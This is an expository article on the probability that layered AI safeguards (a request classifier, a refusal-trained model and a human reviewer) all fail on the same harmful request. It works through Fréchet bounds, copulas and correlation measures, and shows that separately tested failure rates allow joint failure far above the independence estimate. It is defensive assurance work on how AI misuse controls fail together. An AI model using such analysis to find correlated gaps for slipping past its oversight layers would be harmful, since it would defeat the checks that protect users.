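# How partial knowledge of dependence narrows bounds on the joint failure of AI safeguards

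## What do separate failure rates say about joint failure?

Developers of AI systems rarely rely on a single safeguard against misuse. A chatbot may have a classifier that screens incoming requests, a language model trained to refuse harmful ones, and human reviewers who look at suspicious conversations. Engineers call this defence in depth, meaning that several protections guard against the same hazard so that the system can stay safe even if some of them fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares the idea with practice in nuclear power and gives the usual reason for adopting it in AI, that no single safety technique guarantees enough safety.

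The value of layered safeguards depends on how often they all fail on the same request, but tests usually measure each safeguard's failure rate separately. These separate rates limit the joint failure rate to a range, which is often very wide. Knowing more about how the failures depend on each other can narrow that range.

### Failure rates and the independence product

A safeguard's failure rate is the probability that, taken alone, it fails to stop a harmful input drawn from a stated distribution. The running example has a classifier that misses 2% of harmful requests (a = 0.02) and a refusal-trained model that complies with 10% of them (b = 0.10). When a third layer is needed, the example adds a human reviewer who misses 20% (c = 0.20). These rates are invented for illustration.

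The joint failure rate, J, is the probability that all the safeguards fail on the same input. For the classifier and the model, J is the share of harmful requests that the classifier misses and the model complies with.

"Taken alone" means that b is the model's compliance rate on all harmful requests, as if the classifier were off. In deployment, the model receives only the requests that the classifier misses, so J equals a multiplied by the model's compliance rate on those requests. If the failures are independent, that rate is also 10%, and J = ab = 0.002, or two harmful requests in a thousand. This figure is called the independence product.

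Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the same multiplication to prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in the text a model reads. In their example, the model refuses 60% of direct attacks, an input classifier stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%, so 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%, get through. They add that this calculation does not hold when layers come from the same model family or miss attacks in the same language.

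Every failure rate, and every statement about dependence, applies to a particular distribution of inputs. A classifier that misses 2% of the harmful requests in a benchmark may miss many more of the requests written by determined attackers, and the overlap between its misses and the model's may also change. If an attacker finds one request that reliably defeats both safeguards and sends only that request, a, b and J are all close to 1. Two rates from different test sets do not belong in the same calculation, because there may be no population of requests that has both. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), which certifies chains of AI agents, defines a certificate as covering only the mix of tasks, the model versions and the arrangement of agents from which its evidence came.

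### The Fréchet bounds

If an analyst knows only a and b, J can lie anywhere from max(0, a + b − 1) to min(a, b). These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) traces the inequality to George Boole's work of 1854 and credits Maurice Fréchet with proving in 1935 that no narrower interval is valid without information about dependence.

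For the upper bound, every request on which both safeguards fail is one on which the classifier fails, so J ≤ a, and one on which the model fails, so J ≤ b. For the lower bound, adding a and b counts the joint failures twice, so the share of requests on which at least one safeguard fails is a + b − J. This share cannot exceed 1, so J ≥ a + b − 1. J is also a probability, so J ≥ 0.

In the example, a + b − 1 is −0.88, so the lower bound is zero and J lies in [0, 0.02]. Suppose that, out of 1,000 harmful requests, the classifier misses 20 and the model answers 100. The two rates fix the size of each group but not their overlap, which can be anywhere from 0 to 20 requests, so both ends of the interval are possible.

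| Per 1,000 harmful requests | No overlap | Independence | Full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safeguards fail | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Only the classifier fails | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| Only the model fails | 100 | 98 | 80 |
| Neither fails | 880 | 882 | 900 |
| Model's compliance rate on the classifier's misses | 0% | 10% | 100% |

All three columns have identical separate failure rates, so no amount of testing the safeguards one at a time can distinguish between them. Under full overlap, J is ten times the independence product and equals the classifier's own failure rate, because the model answers every harmful request that the classifier misses. The model's refusals don't reduce joint failure, since they all fall on requests that the classifier would have stopped anyway.

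Improving the weaker safeguard does not lower this worst case. If the model complied with 5% of harmful requests instead of 10%, the independence product would halve to 0.001, but the upper bound would stay at 0.02. Adding a layer weaker than the best existing one does not lower the upper bound either. For three safeguards, the bounds are max(0, a + b + c − 2) and min(a, b, c), so adding the human reviewer reduces the product to 0.0004 but leaves the upper bound at 0.02, fifty times the product. In the prompt-injection illustration, the bounds replace the 6% residual with an interval from 0 to 30%.

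Not knowing how layers depend on each other matters much less for estimating the probability that they all work than the probability that they all fail. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) considers an agent built on a large language model, with illustrative success rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 for its three layers. The probability that all three succeed is 0.787 under independence and at least 0.77 under any dependence. The probability that all three fail is 0.0004 under independence but could be as high as 0.05, more than a hundred times as large.

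In an older engineering example that includes both kinds of event, Ferson and colleagues calculate the probability that a pressure tank ruptures. Assuming independence, they get about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ per demand. With no assumption about dependence, the interval runs from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. Nearly all of the rise from the independence figure to the upper bound comes from the one step where a pressure switch and the shutdown mechanism behind it must both fail. They conclude that analysts should by default assume nothing about dependence, and should justify independence if they assume it.

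Some recent work on AI assurance follows the same rule. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for decisions about deploying AI systems, prescribes the Fréchet interval for any two controls unless they have been shown to be independent. *SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026), a design for layered guardrails, uses the smallest of several detectors' separate miss rates as an upper bound on their joint miss rate, and allows multiplying the rates only if the detectors are independent. *R-BED* as a whole has not been empirically validated, but the interval hardly needs validation because it follows from the separate rates by arithmetic.

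### Failure correlation

Between the two bounds, a single further number settles J. Write down a 1 for each request on which a safeguard fails and a 0 for each request on which it does not. The failure correlation, φ, is the ordinary correlation between the classifier's column of 0s and 1s and the model's. The classifier's column has mean a and variance a(1 − a), and the model's has mean b and variance b(1 − b). Multiplying the columns together gives a 1 only where both safeguards fail, so the mean of the product is J and the covariance is J − ab. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

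φ = (J − ab) / √(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)),

and therefore

J = ab + φ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

In the example, the square root is 0.042. A φ of only 0.05 makes J = 0.0041, about twice the independence product, and a φ of 0.2 makes it 0.0104, about five times the product. Modest correlations have large relative effects because the independence product is so small.

φ cannot take every value from −1 to 1. Setting φ = 1 in the formula would give J = 0.044, more than twice the rate at which the classifier fails at all. Inserting the two ends of the Fréchet interval gives the true range: −0.002/0.042 = −0.048 at the bottom and 0.018/0.042 = 0.429 at the top. A correlation of 1 would require the two columns to be identical, and a column with 20 ones in it cannot be identical to a column with 100. In general, when a is the smaller rate, the highest attainable value is √(a(1 − b)/(b(1 − a))), which reaches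 1 only if a = b. The lowest value is close to zero for a similar reason. A correlation of −1 would need every harmful request to defeat exactly one safeguard, and here 880 requests in a thousand, at the very least, defeat neither.

Ferson and colleagues show that assuming an unattainable correlation can produce a negative joint probability. For events with probabilities 0.29 and 0.22, the correlation can only lie between −0.339 and 0.831, and assuming a correlation of −1 gives a joint probability of −0.124.

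A reported φ therefore means little without the two failure rates. A value of 0.4 is almost the maximum for the classifier and the model in the example, but less than half the maximum for two safeguards that each fail on 10% of requests. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that when the agents being compared fail at different rates, φ can reverse the apparent ranking of two experimental conditions by strength of dependence. They also point out that pairwise correlations do not determine outcomes that involve three components, so an analyst who knew φ for each pair among classifier, model and reviewer would generally still not know the share of requests that defeat all three.

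### Scores, thresholds and copulas

φ describes two safeguards at one setting, and settings change. A classifier typically computes a continuous score for each request, with higher values for greater suspicion, and blocks the request if the score reaches a threshold. It fails when a harmful request scores below the threshold. One can imagine a similar score behind the model's refusals and the reviewer's verdicts, though nobody may be able to observe it directly.

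Joint failure does not depend on the units of the scores, so we can replace each score with its rank, the share of harmful requests that score no higher. A classifier with a failure rate of 0.02 fails on the lowest 2% of requests in its ranking, and the model fails on the lowest 10% in its own. A copula is a function C that gives, for any u and v between 0 and 1, the probability C(u, v) that a request falls in both the lowest share u of the first ranking and the lowest share v of the second. Since failure is a low score, J = C(a, b), which is C(0.02, 0.10) in the example.

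*Measures of association for approximating copulas* (2025) lists the properties a function C needs to be a copula. C must be zero when u or v is zero, it must equal the other argument when one of them is 1, and it must assign a non-negative probability to every rectangle of ranks. Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that any joint distribution of two scores consists of the two separate distributions and a copula that links them, and that there is only one such copula if the scores are continuous. Conversely, any copula can link any two separate distributions. Separate failure rates therefore place no restriction on C, which is why we can learn so little about J from them.

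Three copulas serve as reference points:

- Opposite dependence, max(u + v − 1, 0), in which the two scores rank requests in exactly reverse order.
- Independence, uv.
- Perfect dependence, min(u, v), in which the two scores rank requests in the same order.

At (0.02, 0.10), the three copulas give 0, 0.002 and 0.02, the joint failure rates in the table above. The first and third are the Fréchet bounds. Each bound is itself a copula, as *Copula-based statistical dependence visualizations* (2022) explains, so a single pair of rankings can attain it at every combination of thresholds. With three or more scores, this is true only of the upper bound. The lower bound is no longer a copula, but *An invitation to coupling and copulas* (2015) gives the theorem that some copula still reaches it for each particular set of rates.

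A copula describes how two safeguards' scores are related, separately from how strictly each safeguard is set. Suppose the operator tightens the classifier so that the share of harmful requests it misses falls from 2% to 1%. If the two scores ranked requests in the same order before, they still do, and J falls from C(0.02, 0.10) = 0.02 to C(0.01, 0.10) = 0.01. The failure correlation also falls, from 0.429 to 0.302, even though the relation between the scores has not changed.

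Partial knowledge of dependence restricts C. Positive quadrant dependence requires C(u, v) to be at least uv at every pair of thresholds. A rank correlation summarizes the agreement between the two rankings in one number, and a parametric copula fixes the shape of C up to one or a few parameters. How much any of these narrows the interval for J depends on how tightly it constrains C at (0.02, 0.10), near the corner where both scores are lowest.

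## How much does knowing the sign of the dependence help?

The simplest restriction on C(0.02, 0.10) specifies which side of the independence product it lies on. Failures are positively dependent if J is at least ab and negatively dependent if J is at most ab. Independence satisfies both definitions, so the sign gives the direction of any dependence but not its strength.

### The sign bounds

Knowing the sign of the dependence replaces one end of the Fréchet interval with ab. Under positive dependence, J lies in [ab, min(a, b)]. Under negative dependence, J lies in [max(0, a + b − 1), ab]. Neither interval can be narrowed without more information, because J equals ab under independence, min(a, b) under perfect dependence and max(0, a + b − 1) under opposite dependence.

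The three formulas for the interval ends are older than their use as sign bounds. Wise and Henrion (2013), in *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, which dates from 1986, gave them as the probability of "A and B" under minimum correlation, independence and maximum correlation. They were comparing how expert systems combined uncertain propositions, and they found that fuzzy set theory and, under some conditions, the medical system Mycin calculated as if correlation were always at its maximum. Ferson and colleagues, who write out the sign intervals, credit the idea of using a sign to Williamson's 1989 doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Arithmetic*. Williamson suggested that an analyst who knows little else about two events may still be confident of the direction of their dependence.

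Ferson and colleagues illustrate positive dependence with two events whose probabilities are 0.003 and 0.005. The product is 0.000015 and the smaller probability is 0.003, so the joint probability lies in [0.000015, 0.003]. (Their printed calculation mistakenly takes the minimum of 0.001 and 0.002, but gives the right result.) Negative dependence would give [0, 0.000015].

In the running example, the joint failure probability lies in [0.002, 0.02] under positive dependence and in [0, 0.002] under negative dependence. Positive dependence means that the model complies with 10% to 100% of the requests that the classifier misses, while negative dependence means that it complies with at most 10%.

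Knowing that the dependence is negative narrows the bounds much more here than knowing that it is positive. When a + b is at most 1, the Fréchet interval runs from 0 to min(a, b). The independence product equals min(a, b) multiplied by max(a, b), so it lies a fraction max(a, b) of the way up the interval. With b = 0.10 as the larger rate, positive dependence removes the bottom tenth of the interval and negative dependence removes the top nine tenths. The imbalance grows as the weaker safeguard improves. If the model complied with only 1% of harmful requests, the larger rate would be a = 0.02, and positive dependence would remove only the bottom 2% of the interval.

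When harm occurs only if every safeguard fails, positive dependence therefore makes the independence product the best case and leaves the worst case unchanged. Suppose a developer may deploy the system only if J is at most 0.001. Positive dependence is enough to show that the system does not qualify, since J is at least 0.002. If the limit is 0.005 instead, negative dependence would show that the system qualifies, but positive dependence would not settle whether it does.

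Under negative dependence, improving the weaker safeguard also lowers the upper bound. Halving the model's failure rate to 5% halves the bound, from 0.002 to 0.001. Under positive dependence, or with no assumption about dependence, the same improvement leaves the bound at 0.02.

The same pattern holds when the failure rates themselves are uncertain. Ferson and colleagues take one probability between 0.0015 and 0.0025 and another between 0.00025 and 0.00035. If nothing is known about the dependence, the joint probability can be anywhere between 0 and 0.00035. Knowing that the dependence is positive raises the lower bound to 0.000000375 but doesn't change the upper bound. Knowing that it is negative lowers the upper bound by a factor of 400, to 0.000000875.

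### When any single failure causes harm

These conclusions reverse for a system that fails as soon as one part fails. The probability of at least one failure is a + b − J, so a larger overlap makes it smaller. With the rates of the running example, that probability lies between 0.10 and 0.118 under positive dependence and between 0.118 and 0.12 under negative dependence. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) studies such a system. A language model first classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack, and an error at either step makes the result wrong. Li proves that positive dependence helps this system and would hurt a redundant one, which fails only if every part fails. Layered safeguards can be both kinds of system at once. A harmful request succeeds only if every layer fails to stop it, but a harmless request is blocked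 if any layer wrongly rejects it, so positive dependence between wrongful rejections means fewer harmless requests are blocked.

### Positive quadrant dependence

A sign for two failures applies to one pair of thresholds. An operator who expects to change the thresholds needs a statement about the scores themselves. Lehmann (1966), in *Some Concepts of Dependence*, gave three successively stronger definitions of positive dependence between two variables. The weakest of them is positive quadrant dependence (PQD), which requires two scores to be low together at least as often as under independence, wherever the thresholds are. If X is the classifier's score and Y the model's, each of the following conditions is equivalent to the others:

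- At every pair of thresholds s and t, the probability that X is at most s while Y is at most t is no smaller than the product of the two separate probabilities.
- C(u, v) ≥ uv for all u and v between 0 and 1.
- P(Y ≤ t | X ≤ s) ≥ P(Y ≤ t) for every t and every s that the classifier's score sometimes falls to or below. Learning that the classifier's score is low never makes a low score from the model less likely.
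- The probability that X exceeds s while Y exceeds t is also no smaller than the corresponding product, whatever s and t are.

The last condition, on high scores, follows from the one on low scores. The share of requests above both thresholds is 1 − u − v + C(u, v), and under independence it would be 1 − u − v + uv. The difference is C(u, v) − uv, the same as for low scores. Safeguards with PQD scores therefore also catch the same requests at least as often as independent safeguards would.

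For two events, positive dependence, PQD and non-negative correlation are all the same condition, J ≥ ab. PQD reduces to this condition because, when failures are recorded as 0s and 1s, only one threshold separates the two values. The numerator of the failure correlation φ is J − ab, so φ ≥ 0 exactly when J ≥ ab.

For scores, the correlation can be positive even when the dependence is negative at some pairs of thresholds, because correlation averages over all thresholds. Kimeldorf and Sampson (1989), in *A Framework for Positive Dependence*, give an example with three groups. The table reverses both scales to adapt the example to safeguards that fail at low scores.

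| Share of harmful requests | Classifier's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 45% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 |

The correlation between the scores is slightly positive, at about 0.05. Suppose the model fails when its score is below 0.25, which happens on 45% of requests. If the classifier fails when its score is below 0.75, it misses 55% of requests, including every request on which the model fails. J is then 0.45, well above the independence product of about 0.25. If the operator tightens the classifier so that it fails only below 0.25, it misses only the last group, to which the model gives its highest score. J falls to zero, against a product of 0.045, so the dependence between the failures is now negative even though the scores haven't changed.

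Kimeldorf and Sampson require any property called positive dependence to still hold after a score is transformed by an increasing function. Positive quadrant dependence (PQD) meets this requirement, but such a transformation can make a non-negative covariance negative. If two scores are jointly normal, however, a non-negative correlation implies PQD.

Ferson and colleagues warn that even a correlation of 0.999 does not establish PQD, and a small change to perfect dependence shows why. Suppose the classifier and the model rank harmful requests in the same order, except that the model reverses the lowest 12%. Reversing the lowest share w of one ranking lowers Spearman's rank correlation from 1 to 1 − 2w³, which is still 0.997 here. The classifier misses the lowest 2% in its ranking. The model ranks those requests between the 10% and 12% marks, just above the requests on which it fails, so J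 is zero.

Conversely, if the two rankings agree on the lowest 2% and run in reverse order everywhere else, the rank correlation is −0.88, yet the model fails on every request the classifier misses and J is 0.02.

### From a positive correlation to perfect dependence

Ferson and colleagues arrange the sign assumptions in a lattice, a diagram in which each step down adds information and can only narrow the result. At the top is no assumption. Below it come the claims that the correlation between the scores is at least zero or at most zero. An exact correlation of zero satisfies both. PQD lies below a non-negative correlation, and its mirror image, negative quadrant dependence (C(u, v) ≤ uv everywhere), lies below a non-positive one. At the bottom are the three copulas that fix the relation completely. The running example gives these intervals:

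| Assumption about the two scores | Interval for J |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 0.02 |
| Correlation at least zero | 0 to 0.02 |
| Correlation at most zero | 0 to 0.02 |
| Correlation exactly zero | 0 to 0.02 |
| Positive quadrant dependence | 0.002 to 0.02 |
| Negative quadrant dependence | 0 to 0.002 |
| Opposite dependence | 0 |
| Independence | 0.002 |
| Perfect dependence | 0.02 |

Knowing the sign of the correlation between two scores does not narrow the Fréchet interval. The first arrangement above has a positive correlation with J at the lower end of the interval, and the second has a negative correlation with J at the upper end. Blending the first with opposite dependence, or the second with perfect dependence, can bring the correlation to exactly zero without changing J. Reporting that two scores are "uncorrelated" therefore does not narrow the interval either, whereas independence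 would fix J at 0.002.

Knowing that variables have positive quadrant dependence (PQD) narrows the bounds, but Ferson and colleagues found that it helps least in the tails, where risk analysts usually want the most help. In their first example, they bounded the distribution of the sum of two variables, each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 25. The PQD assumption tightened the bounds noticeably in the middle and least at the extremes. In a second example, with less precisely specified variables, it removed little more than one corner of the uncertainty. They add that the effect varies between problems and that analysts shouldn't dismiss such knowledge without studying the case at hand.

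The pattern can be calculated exactly for continuous scores. Suppose a system converts each of the two scores to a rank between 0 and 1, adds the ranks, and fails when the sum is z or less. For z up to 1, the failure rate lies between 0 and z if nothing is known about dependence, and between z²/4 and z − z²/4 under positive quadrant dependence (PQD). At z = 1, PQD halves the width of the interval, from [0, 1] to [0.25, 0.75]. At z = 0.1, it reduces the width by only 5%, from [0, 0.1] to [0.0025, 0.0975].

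Separate safeguards behave in the same way. If both failed on half of all harmful requests, PQD would remove half of the Fréchet interval for J. At failure rates of 2% and 10%, it would remove a tenth. Safeguards good enough to deploy rarely fail, which puts them near the corner where both scores are lowest, so PQD narrows the interval least for the systems developers would want to certify.

Analysts also can't detect a wrong sign from the arithmetic. A table of correlations among several variables must satisfy a consistency condition, which software can check automatically. Ferson and colleagues point out that sign assumptions have no equivalent condition, so analysts can specify almost any pattern of signs without producing a contradiction. They therefore need data or theoretical reasons to support a sign.

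That support must also apply to the mix of requests for which J is being bounded. Kimeldorf and Sampson show that pooling two PQD populations keeps the property if each score has the same distribution in both, but can destroy it otherwise. Suppose the classifier fails on 3% of one half of harmful requests and the model on 5%, while on the other half, which is a different type of request, the rates are 1% and 15%. The overall rates are still 2% and 10%. If failures are independent within each type, J is 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0015 for the first and 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.0015 for the second, so it is 0.0015 overall, below the independence product of 0.002. The failures are therefore negatively dependent in the whole population, so evidence of a sign for one type of request may not carry over to traffic that mixes several.

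### Three layers

With the human reviewer added, the independence product is abc = 0.0004. If the three failures are positively dependent, meaning that J is at least this product, J lies in [0.0004, 0.02]. The upper bound is still the smallest of the three failure rates, because perfect dependence among the three layers is a form of positive dependence.

Testing the safeguards in pairs cannot establish this sign, because pairwise signs do not determine the sign for the triple. For example, suppose two fair coins determine which safeguards fail. The first safeguard fails if the first coin shows heads, the second fails if the second coin shows heads, and the third fails if exactly one coin shows heads. Each safeguard fails half the time, and every pair is independent because any two fail together a quarter of the time. But all three never fail together, so J is zero, below the one eighth that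 independence of the triple would give. If the third safeguard instead fails when the coins match, every pair is still independent, but J is one quarter, above one eighth.

Knowing that every pair of safeguards has strictly positive dependence doesn't help. Suppose we replace a tenth of the cases in the first version with ones in which all three safeguards fail together or succeed together, with equal probability. Every pair now fails together 27.5% of the time, more than the 25% expected under independence. But all three fail together only 5% of the time, less than the 12.5% expected if all three were independent.

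Pairwise independence also leaves J uncertain at realistic failure rates. Suppose tests show that the classifier, the model and the reviewer are independent in every pair. The classifier and the model then both fail on 20 of every 10,000 harmful requests. The reviewer may catch all 20 or none of them. In either case, the number of requests that it misses when only one other layer fails can adjust to keep both of its pairs independent. J can therefore be anything from 0 to 0.002, while independence among all three would give 0.0004. Li proves more generally that for three or more stages, neither pairwise correlations nor exact pairwise overlaps determine the risk of the whole chain.

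Pairwise information gives an upper bound. All three layers can fail only when the classifier and the model both fail, so if those two are negatively dependent, J is at most 0.002, regardless of the reviewer. Lowering the bound to 0.0004 would require negative dependence among all three layers jointly.

Statisticians have stronger notions of positive dependence that do cover the triple. Positive orthant dependence extends PQD to any number of scores. Its lower form requires all the scores to be low together at least as often as under independence, at every combination of thresholds, which gives J ≥ abc directly. Its upper form requires the same of high scores. The two forms are equivalent for two scores but not for three. If the third safeguard in the coin example fails when the coins match, joint failure is twice as likely as under independence, but the three safeguards never all succeed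 together.

Association is a stronger condition that implies PQD. Kimeldorf and Sampson, who credit the definition to work by Esary and others in 1967, call X and Y associated if any two functions f(X, Y) and g(X, Y) that increase in both variables have a non-negative covariance whenever that covariance exists. The same definition extends to three or more variables. If the 0/1 failure records of the classifier, the model and the reviewer are associated, the lower bound follows in two steps. First, if f is 1 when the classifier and the model both fail, and g is 1 when the reviewer fails, their covariance is non-negative, so J is at least the joint failure rate of the classifier and the model multiplied by 0.20. Second, applying the definition to the classifier and the model shows that their joint failure rate is at least 0.002, so J is at least 0.0004.

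## How much does a range for a correlation help?

Knowing the sign of a dependence doesn't tell us how strong it is. Analysts usually express strength as a correlation, but "the two safeguards have a correlation of 0.2" could refer to the failures, recorded as 0s and 1s, or to the scores behind them. In the running example, a failure correlation of exactly 0.2 fixes J at 0.0104. If the scores instead have a rank correlation of exactly 0.2, J can be anywhere from 0 to 0.02, the same interval as with no information about dependence.

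### A range for the failure correlation

The failure correlation φ determines J once a and b are known, so a range for φ gives a range for J. In the example, J = 0.002 + 0.042φ. If φ lies between 0 and 0.2, J lies between 0.002 and 0.0104, and this upper limit is about half the Fréchet upper bound. The highest attainable φ is 0.429, and any part of the range above it has no effect, so a range from 0.3 to 0.6 gives J between 0.0146 and 0.02.

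Dividing the formula for J by the independence product shows how far a given φ moves the joint failure rate in relative terms:

J/(ab) = 1 + φ√((1 − a)(1 − b)/(ab)).

The square root is 21 for failure rates of 2% and 10%. It grows without limit as the failure rates fall, so the same correlation matters more for better safeguards. The table covers two safeguards with equal failure rates.

| Failure rate of each safeguard | Independence product | J if φ = 0.05 | J if φ = 0.2 | J at φ = 0.2 as a multiple of the product |
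|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.0145 | 0.028 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0006 | 0.0021 | 21 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.000051 | 0.0002 | 201 |

In the last row, nearly all of J comes from the correlation. When a = b, the share of requests getting past the first safeguard that also get past the second is J/a = a + φ(1 − a), which is close to φ when a is small. A second safeguard that stops 99.9% of harmful requests when tested alone would stop only about 80% of those that get past the first. Reducing both failure rates tenfold would reduce the independence product by a factor of 100, but would reduce J by a factor of only about 10 if φ stayed at 0.2.

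Ferson and colleagues call it a myth that analysts can safely ignore small correlations. They trace the idea to a 1992 paper by Smith and others, which suggested it for estimates of means, where a weak correlation often changes little. But dependence can greatly change the probability of an extreme outcome, such as the joint failure of two good safeguards. If a developer may deploy the system only when J is at most 0.005, someone has to show that φ is at most 0.071.

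An upper bound on the probability that any two layers both fail is also an upper bound on J, the probability that all three fail. If the correlation φ is between 0 and 0.2 for every pair, the classifier and the model give the lowest such bound, so J is at most 0.0104, though it can still be zero.

### A rank correlation between the scores

The two common rank correlations are Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho. For two harmful requests drawn at random, Kendall's tau is the probability that the two scores put them in the same order, minus the probability that they put them in opposite orders. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. It equals 1 − 6D, where D is the average squared difference between a request's two ranks, with ranks scaled to run from 0 to 1. Both tau and rho equal 1 when the rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

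To find out what a value of tau implies about J, it is easier to start from J and ask which values of tau are possible. Thresholds divide the harmful requests into four groups:

- Both safeguards fail: a share J.
- Only the classifier fails: a share a − J.
- Only the model fails: a share b − J.
- Neither fails: a share 1 − a − b + J.

If one request defeats only the classifier and another defeats only the model, the classifier scores the first lower and the model scores the second lower, so the two rankings must order this pair differently. Two requests drawn at random form such a pair with probability 2(a − J)(b − J). The rankings can order every other pair the same way. This happens if the classifier's order, from lowest score to highest, is "both fail", "only the classifier fails", "only the model fails", "neither fails", and the model's order swaps the two middle groups but is otherwise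 identical. Tau is 1 minus twice the probability that the rankings order a random pair differently, so it can be at most 1 − 4(a − J)(b − J).

For the lowest value, take one request that defeats both safeguards and another that defeats neither. Both safeguards score the first one lower, so the rankings must agree about this pair, and they can disagree about all the others. Putting the two results together,

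4J(1 − a − b + J) − 1 ≤ tau ≤ 1 − 4(a − J)(b − J).

The same two arrangements give the extreme values of rho. Nelsen (2006), a textbook on copulas, contains a proof that among all copulas with C(a, b) = J, one arrangement has the largest C at every pair of thresholds and the other has the smallest. Bouezmarni, Mesfioui and Tajar (2009), in *On Concordance Measures for Discrete Data and Dependence Properties of Poisson Model*, give a short proof that tau and rho can only rise when C rises everywhere. In the arrangement with the highest rho, only the two middle groups change rank. The group that defeats only the classifier moves by b − J and the group that defeats only the model moves by a − J, so D is (a − J)(b − J)² + (b − J)(a − J)². Reversing one of the rankings changes the sign of rho, and the same calculation then gives the lowest value, with "both fail" and "neither fails" as the groups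 that move:

−1 + 6J(1 − a − b + J)(1 − a − b + 2J) ≤ rho ≤ 1 − 6(a − J)(b − J)(a + b − 2J).

Turning these inequalities around gives bounds on J for a known tau or rho. Roger Nelsen and co-authors published them in 2001. Lux and Papapantoleon (2016), in *Improved Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds on d-copulas and applications in model-free finance*, extend the method to more than two variables and to any continuous measure of dependence that increases with C. For tau, the inversion only requires solving a quadratic equation. J is at least

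½[a + b − √((a − b)² + 1 − tau)]

and at most

½[a + b − 1 + √((1 − a − b)² + 1 + tau)],

and the Fréchet bounds apply wherever they are tighter.

In the running example, the Fréchet bounds are almost always tighter. J can be 0 as long as tau is at most 1 − 4 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.992, and it can be 0.02 as long as tau is at least 4 × 0.02 × 0.90 − 1 = −0.928. Learning that tau has some exact value between −0.928 and 0.992, or lies in a range within those limits, therefore doesn't narrow the interval. For rho, the limits are −0.901 and 0.9986.

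At a tau of 0.992, the two scores agree on which request ranks higher in 99.6% of all pairs of harmful requests, and at −0.928 they agree in only 3.6%. Tau alone guarantees that J is at least the independence product only if tau exceeds 0.993.

The rarer the failures, the less a rank correlation reveals about them:

| Separate failure rates | Values of tau that leave the Fréchet interval unchanged | Values of rho that leave it unchanged |
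|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | only 0 | none |
| 20% and 20% | −0.36 to 0.84 | −0.04 to 0.904 |
| 2% and 10% | −0.928 to 0.992 | −0.901 to 0.9986 |
| 0.1% and 0.1% | −0.996 to 0.999996 | −0.994 to 0.99999999 |

Rank correlations can narrow the bounds when failures are common. If each safeguard failed on half of all harmful requests, a rho of 0.5 would raise the lower bound on J from 0 to 0.153. At failure rates of 20%, even a rho of 0.9 has no effect. A tau of exactly zero does not narrow the Fréchet interval at any failure rates. Ferson and colleagues state this without proof, and the formulas confirm it.

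### Adding positive quadrant dependence

Positive quadrant dependence (PQD) and a modest rank correlation are both weak pieces of information, and even together they allow the worst case. This is so even though PQD excludes arrangements in which low scores coincide less often than they would under independence, and a modest rank correlation seems to exclude very strong dependence.

Suppose every request that the classifier misses also defeats the model, so J = 0.02 and the group that defeats only the classifier is empty. Suppose also that the two scores are independent within each of the other three groups. Each of these groups then fills a rectangular block of the square of ranks, and the copula spreads the group's probability evenly over its block.

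The excess of this copula over independence, C(u, v) − uv, is shaped like a tent. It peaks at (a, b), where it equals J − ab = 0.018, and falls to zero at the edges of the square. It is never negative, so the scores are PQD. Rho is always 12 times the average excess over the square. Here that average is a quarter of the peak, so rho = 3(J − ab) = 0.054. Tau is 2(J − ab) = 0.036, because pairs of requests from the same block, or from blocks that differ in only one safeguard's verdict, agree and disagree equally often, so they cancel out.

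The model's refusals add nothing to the classifier's protection here, even though most analysts would call a rank correlation of 0.054 negligible. Blending this copula with perfect dependence produces every higher value of rho while keeping J at 0.02 and the scores PQD. A similar blend keeps J at 0.002 for any rho from 0 up to 0.9988. So if the scores are known to be PQD, also knowing that rho has a particular value between 0.054 and 0.9988 doesn't narrow the interval for J, which remains 0.002 to 0.02. Only a rho very close to zero could lower the upper bound. If rho is exactly zero, the excess must be zero everywhere, because PQD prevents it from being negative. The scores are then independent, and J is 0.002.

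Tau and rho cannot cover the usual range from −1 to 1 when they are calculated from the 0/1 failure records instead of the scores. Bouezmarni and colleagues point out that this happens when data take only a few distinct values. For 0/1 records, their formulas reduce to tau = 2(J − ab) and rho = 3(J − ab), whose maximum values in the example are 0.036 and 0.054. A tau of 0.036 would therefore prove that the overlap is complete if it were calculated from failure records, but would prove nothing about the overlap if it were calculated from scores. Bouezmarni and colleagues propose dividing each measure by its attainable maximum. Most statistical software corrects for ties in another way, which makes both measures equal to φ for 0/1 data. Anyone reporting a "rank correlation between safeguards" therefore needs to say which data and which version they used.

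### Why an average reveals so little about the corner

Rho averages how far C exceeds its value under independence across all pairs of thresholds, while J depends on that excess at one point near a corner of the square. Tau is also an average, taken over all pairs of requests. In the example, the classifier catches 98% of harmful requests, and the order of those caught requests strongly affects both rho and tau but does not affect joint failure.

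An exercise in Nelsen's textbook shows that rho can be zero even when each score determines the other. Suppose that two scores rank the middle 79% of requests identically, but the lowest 10.3% in each ranking are the highest 10.3% in the other, in reverse order. The agreement in the middle offsets the disagreement at the ends, so rho is zero. In the running example, J would also be zero, because the model would give its highest scores to the requests that the classifier misses. Reversing one ranking produces perfect agreement at the ends and disagreement in the middle. Rho is still zero, but J is now 0.02.

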